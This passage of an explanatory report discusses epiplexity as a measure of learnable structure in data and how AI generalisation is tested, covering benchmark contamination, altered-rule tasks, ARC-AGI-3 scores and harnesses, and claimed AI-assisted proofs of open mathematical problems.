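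Finzi and colleagues tested the idea with simple cellular automata, each a row of 64 cells that are either on or off. They trained language models to predict the state of a row after 48 steps. The rules are about equally short, but they produced very different data. The models quickly learned everything about rule 15, which produces a periodic pattern. They learned nothing about rule 30, whose results look random. With rule 54, which produces moving shapes that collide, they kept improving for a long time, so simple processing had produced structure that took a lot of computation to learn.

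Epiplexity depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code, because it no longer has to discover how the data are generated. AlphaZero had the rules from the start but still had to learn to play well, because working out the best move from the rules alone would have taken far too long.

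The same reasoning applies to human text. A model can learn an ability that the process behind its data did not use. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a murder mystery, adapted from a remark by Sutskever. The writer can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a model that predicts the name before the detective reveals it has to reason from the clues to the culprit. In a simple experiment, the researchers generated sequences from a table of probabilities and showed the model only part of the table. The model learned to estimate the missing entries from the sequence, which the generating program never had to do. This is another reason to doubt that imitating people limits a model to their abilities.

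Epiplexity can also be used to compare data sources. It can be roughly estimated from an ordinary training run by adding up how far the loss on each new batch exceeds the final loss. Using a more rigorous method, with models of up to 160 million weights, Finzi and colleagues found the most structure in web text, less in records of chess games and the least in small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was effectively random for the models, mostly the exact values of pixels. In estimates for much larger models, language again had the most structure. Video had less than images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames repeat so much. This is a poor sign for Morris's hope that video will be the next great source of data.

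These are measurements of particular networks with particular amounts of computation. The mathematical guarantees are much weaker, and show only that data with slowly growing epiplexity exist if a standard cryptographic assumption is true.

The arrangement of the data matters as well as the source. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games written in two ways, one with the moves before the final board and one with the board first. Predicting the moves from the final board is harder and gave a higher epiplexity. Models trained on the board-first version were about as good at chess puzzles as models trained on the other, and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

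Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure will be useful for a given task. Chess records scored higher than images, but images would still be more useful for training a model to recognise animals.

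## How current systems do on unfamiliar problems

Testers have to measure directly how well a model solves problems its training data did not cover, because they cannot infer this from how much structure the model learned from that data. For these tests, they can write new questions after training ends, keep questions secret, change the rules of a familiar task, or choose problems that nobody has solved.

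### Contamination

An AI system can do much worse on new problems than on older ones of the same kind. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. It solved all 10 published before its training data ended and none of the 10 recent ones. Solutions to the older problems were on the web, so GPT-4 had probably memorised at least some of them.

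Developers check for contamination by searching the training text for long runs of words that also appear in a test. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 but found that a bug had let some overlaps through, and it could not afford to retrain the model. Such searches also miss paraphrases. In a 2023 experiment, researchers trained a model with 13 billion weights on reworded test questions. It scored about as well as GPT-4 on those tests, and the usual search did not detect the overlap.

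Outsiders cannot run even this check on most leading models, because the developers do not publish their training data. They have to look for clues in what the models write. One clue came from ARC, Chollet's collection of coloured-grid puzzles, which language models receive as grids of digits. ARC has its own convention for which digit stands for which colour. *ARC Prize 2025 Refinement Loops Drive AI Reasoning Progress* (2025), a summary of an analysis by the foundation that runs the tests, mentions models that used the right colours without being told the convention. The models had presumably seen ARC material in training. Hundreds of the puzzles are public, so this doesn't show that they had seen answers to the hidden puzzles.

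Test questions are also hard to keep secret, because testing a commercial model means sending them to its maker's servers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that its 120 "semi-private" puzzles carry some risk of leaking for this reason.

A developer can also train a model on thousands of puzzles that resemble the test. This is not contamination in the usual sense, and it may teach the model something useful, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of learning efficiency as Chollet defines it.

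### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Changing the rules of a common task makes a memorised answer wrong. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues did this with 11 tasks. In one, the model had to add numbers in base 9, where 35 + 46 is 82 instead of 81 because 5 + 6 makes one nine with 2 left over. Other tasks used a version of Python that counts from 1 instead of 0, or a chessboard on which the knights and bishops had swapped places.

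GPT-4 and the other models usually did better than chance under the new rules but much worse than under the normal ones. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood the change, so misreading the instructions does not explain most of the drop. The models had learned methods that were partly general but still depended on the normal rules. People would also be slower at adding in base 9, but someone who understands carrying can get the right answer with enough time.

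*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Tom McCoy and colleagues, kept the rules the same and changed how common the answer was. When GPT-4 decoded messages written in a simple letter-shifting cipher, it was right 51% of the time if the message was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely one. The cipher is no harder in the second case. McCoy and colleagues explained the gap using Bayes' rule:

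probability of an answer given the input ∝ probability of the input given the answer × probability of the answer

The second factor, how common an answer is, makes no difference to a program that decodes perfectly, because the first factor gives every wrong answer a probability of zero. It does affect a network that decodes imprecisely. If the network's decoding favours the correct word, "stoat", over "stout" by 4 to 1, but "stout" is 20 times as common in that kind of sentence, the combined odds are 5 to 1 in favour of "stout".

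Both weaknesses are smaller in reasoning models but still present. McCoy's group tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 and found that it did much better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered 279 hard competition problems so that the usual method no longer worked, and o1-mini's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points. Some of the altered problems may have been harder, but the paper also found that models applied the usual method without checking whether it still worked.

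### Historical discoveries without their names

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) used the same idea to test scientific judgement, in a small test of an open OpenAI model with 20 billion weights. A model that picks out the better of two historical theories may be judging them, or may remember which one was accepted. The model had to say which of two candidate explanations was the reinterpretation, meaning the one that changed how physicists described the world instead of patching the old description. One version of the test kept the names from the historical episode. Another replaced every identifying term but kept the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. The last version also removed the statistics.

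| Episode | Named | Anonymised | Anonymised, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Guessing would score 50%, so on these episodes the model behaved as if it were recalling the answers. Relativity was the exception, probably because its formula, (1 − v²)^(−1/2), is recognisable even when the symbols are renamed. The same thing could happen to a model given the physics of 1911 if later physics had leaked into its training text.

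This is weak evidence about language models in general. The 60 trials are 12 repeats of five episodes, on one fairly small model that is well behind the current leaders, and the paper does not claim that the result extends further. Recall also can't be the whole explanation. The model scored 83% on the named versions of the invented episodes, which have no history to remember, so the names must have helped in some other way, perhaps by indicating what the quantities meant. Without relativity, its anonymised score was 17 out of 48, or 35%, which is low enough to suggest that something biased it towards the wrong candidate. A comparison with physicists who had not encountered these episodes would show how hard the anonymised task is.

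### ARC-AGI

The ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, use unfamiliar tasks rather than disguised versions of familiar ones. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. For example, the first grid in each pair might contain several blue shapes, and the second the same shapes with the largest turned red. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, but solving them requires only ideas that Chollet considers basic to human thought, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

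Language models did badly at these puzzles for five years. Then, in December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored over 75% on the first set, ARC-AGI-1. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmarks' fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues that laboratories had begun tuning systems to ARC's specific logic. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public training puzzles, as the rules allowed. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in early 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format. Less than two years later, GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8% on it and 98.5% on the first version, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to 20 November 2026.

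ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the still grids with 135 small video games. Players get no explanation of the rules, the controls or what counts as winning, so agents must explore and infer the goal for themselves (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). People solved all the games without instructions.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

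score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

At launch, the human baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player took 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count more toward the overall score.

This makes low scores easy to misread. A model that finished every level but took about 3.6 times as many actions as the human player would score 7.8%, which is what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored in July. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, took that score to mean that Sol solved fewer than one game in ten. Sol did get stuck in some games, though. In one, no leading model had got past the first level in the official test, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

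#### From under 1% to 100%

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score in the results published when ARC-AGI-3 launched, at 0.37%, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in late July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for that model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI had complained in July that the standard harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. It reported that Sol scored 38.3% with both features on. OpenAI called this a tripling, which implies a starting score of about 13% rather than the official 7.8%, so the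 two tests may have used different games.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives standard scores for newer models, taken from the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. The table lists them beside the higher scores, for which ARC Prize does not name the harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
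| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepting general settings that any customer can use. By that rule the higher scores are legitimate, though scores from the standard harness are still useful for comparing companies. Training data cannot explain the gap of up to 48 points between two runs, because both runs used the same model.

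#### Practice on similar games

Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored nearly four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, but its 43.4 on Witness was a statistical tie with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Its lead over the older Opus 4.8 was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

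In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, which suggests that it had encountered similar games before. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on this genre of game, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

ARC Prize credits the gain to better reasoning. Opus 5 wrote the games' rules as algebra. GPT-6 Astra described them as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Both models may have been applying habits learned from mathematics and programming, which would be a good example of transfer.

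The two explanations are compatible. Memorising particular games would not have been enough, because the scored games are hidden. When researchers built a harness by hand for one known game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. If practice produced the rise, the models must have learned something that works across many games of this kind. The results on Witness suggest that this knowledge doesn't extend very far beyond such games, at least in Opus 5. The same check on GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2 would show whether this is also true of them.

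Training one model with puzzle games and an otherwise identical one without them would show how much practice matters, but only the AI companies could afford this at such a scale. Smaller systems are easier to inspect. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, and all the winning programs are open source.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Training data cannot contain the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, but it is hard to be sure that nobody has solved it. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he had not known about. "Open" on his site meant only that he had not seen a solution. Terence Tao, who helps track AI work on these problems, has cautioned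 that they vary enormously in difficulty and that some have had little attention from experts.

Later claims concern problems that many experts have tried to solve. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about networks. In September 2026, it announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. This version includes a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted related results on the same day. In December, Faisal still called OpenAI's proof "reported".

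The largest claim came on 20 November, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released only code in Lean, the language AlphaProof uses, totaling about 175,000 files according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean can check that each step follows from the last, but people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relies on no hidden assumptions. A few days later, Ekonomist's *Matematik dünyası bu iddiayı konuşuyor* reported that the code had passed some early independent checks, according to Andrew Sutherland of MIT, and that mathematicians had not yet accepted the result as settled.

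#### Known methods in new places

According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge describes the proof as an adaptation of Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One step of Stepanov's proof uses calculus in a way that breaks down for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced this step with a series of transformations and credits Claude with calculating the length of the series. If his account is accurate, Alpöge supplied the main analogy, and Claude supplied steps that he says he does not yet fully understand.

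That would make the proof a recombination of known ideas, at least in outline. But much of human mathematics also borrows methods from other fields, and finding the substitute may be the hard part. The proof could also contain new ideas that nobody has noticed. Alpöge says a machine-written draft is more than 250,000 pages long, and he warns that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense". Lean can verify that a proof is correct without anyone understanding it, but someone has to read the proof to judge its originality.

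ARC Prize is planning a fourth test, for early 2027, aimed at what it calls the invention gap. Faisal says its tasks require new ideas, not just the application of known ones. This is close to Ord's doubt about hyperpolation, and ARC Prize will have the same difficulty deciding in advance which ideas count as new.

### Breadth, novelty and learning efficiency

The same model can do very well on one of these measures and badly on another. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had a claimed proof of a famous conjecture and an official score of 7.8% on games that people find easy. Part of that gap came from the harness, but even the 38.3% it scored with a different harness is poor compared with the human players' scores. A model can draw on existing mathematical writing to produce a proof, but in an unexplained game it has to find out what matters by trying things. Novel results in a well-documented subject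 are therefore little guide to how quickly a model learns in an undocumented one.

The leading language models write proofs, play unfamiliar games and do office work with one set of weights, whereas AlphaZero needed a new network for each game. They may have gained this breadth by training on many separate kinds of task, and results from smaller models suggest that success on one kind does not bring success on another. ARC Prize lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which use still puzzles, but at 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0%, 61.3% and 2.82% on the same tests. ARC-AGI-3 is scored differently, and a better harness might raise the scores on it, but both models are clearly much better at still puzzles than at games.

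The results are least informative about learning efficiency as Chollet defined it, which takes account of everything a system has already experienced. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes in a game, but not the reasoning between actions or the model's earlier training. GPT-6 Astra needed few moves to learn a new game, but its training had included far more text and practice than any human player has had, and OpenAI has not said how much of that practice involved games.

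Faisal reports that one entry in the 2026 competition, a model with only 76 million weights trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The previous year's winning entry scored 24.03% on the private leaderboard. Because the 2026 model is so small and does not build on a pretrained language model, it presumably learned mostly from puzzles and can do little else. Moderate skill at ARC puzzles therefore does not seem to require learning from human text, although every system that combines such skill with mathematics, programming and conversation has learned from it.
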